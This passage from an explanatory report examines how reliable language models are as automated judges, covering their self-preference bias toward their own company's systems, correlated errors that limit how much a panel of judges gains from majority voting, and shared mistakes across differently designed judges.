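The last column shows how much more often each judge chose its own company's systems than voters did, minus the average of the same figure for the other companies. Three judges favoured their own company and Haiku did the reverse. Luna's figure is too close to zero to show a lean in either direction, but Luna chose Anthropic's systems 25 points more often than voters did. The leans are therefore real, but they differ from judge to judge and do not always favour the judge's own company.

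A judge can favor its own company's systems and still produce a ranking close to the voters'. Flash-Lite had the strongest preference for its own company, yet its ranking was one of the two closest to the voters'. Google's two systems were already first and fourth in the voters' ranking, so favoring them could not move them far. The same kind of bias distorted the rankings of the two larger Claude judges more, placing Claude Opus 4 fourth when the voters had placed it seventh.

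Collecting more verdicts did not solve the problem. The researchers drew repeated samples of up to 100 verdicts for each pair of systems and checked whether the judge reliably picked the voters' winner. Of the 23 pairs with a clear winner, Haiku and Flash-Lite each failed this check on one pair, Sonnet on six, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

The study covers only nine systems, one prompt and one vote per comparison, and a single voter can be careless or have unusual taste. Voters can also prefer a wrong answer, so Opus may have agreed with them less than Haiku did because it gave more weight to correctness. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which could explain its poor result. The researchers also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though they disclose the change and give a practical reason for it. The exact correlations may not carry over to commonsense labels,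 but the study does show that a judge can rank systems poorly even when every system faces the same judge, prompt and procedure.

### Why more judges add little

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce errors if the judges are wrong on different statements. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of statements, the majority is wrong on 10.4% when their errors are independent, but still on 20% when they are all wrong on the same statements.

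*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families answered questions that 100 people had also answered. One of the three datasets, AlphaNLI, tests commonsense plausibility by asking which of two events better explains a short story. In one example, Jim gets ready for a first date, and afterwards the woman ignores all his messages. The two possible explanations are that she wasn't attracted to him and that Jim said he didn't like her.

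Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On AlphaNLI, the judges' errors were correlated (φ = 0.33), so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above about three. The majority vote was right on 88.7% of the questions, while the best single judge was right on 91.2%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 96%.

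The judges also tended to make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Another of the datasets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of its 1,000 questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong.

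A panel still has some value. Kohli could identify the best judge only because people had labelled the questions. A researcher without such labels might pick the worst judge, and using a panel's majority vote reduces that risk. In the Chatbot Arena study, the majority vote of five judges had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human voters, which was better than three of the judges alone and worse than the other two.

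Asking the same judge several times is even less useful. When Yang and colleagues sampled five answers from the smallest Qwen3 judge and took the majority answer, its accuracy rose from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining different models also improved accuracy less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

Judges with different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. It examines 84 cases, from tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies, in which Jev was confident and disagreed with the human label. Three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's type,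 the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers that most people happened not to choose, since people had usually disagreed about the cases that several of them labelled. The same doubt applies to the Chatbot Arena study. Three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons in which each picked a winner, against an expected 3.5%. Voters with unusual taste would produce this pattern even if the judges shared no bias.

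Whether a panel of judges meets the equal-error condition depends on whether its members share a bias. A vote among judges from different companies can reduce self-preference, because each judge favours different systems, but it can't remove a bias they all share. All five judges in the Chatbot Arena study rated the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did, so any majority of them would do the same. Likewise, if every judge misses more errors in stories than in rules, a panel will rate stories too highly relative to rules, and its members' agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.
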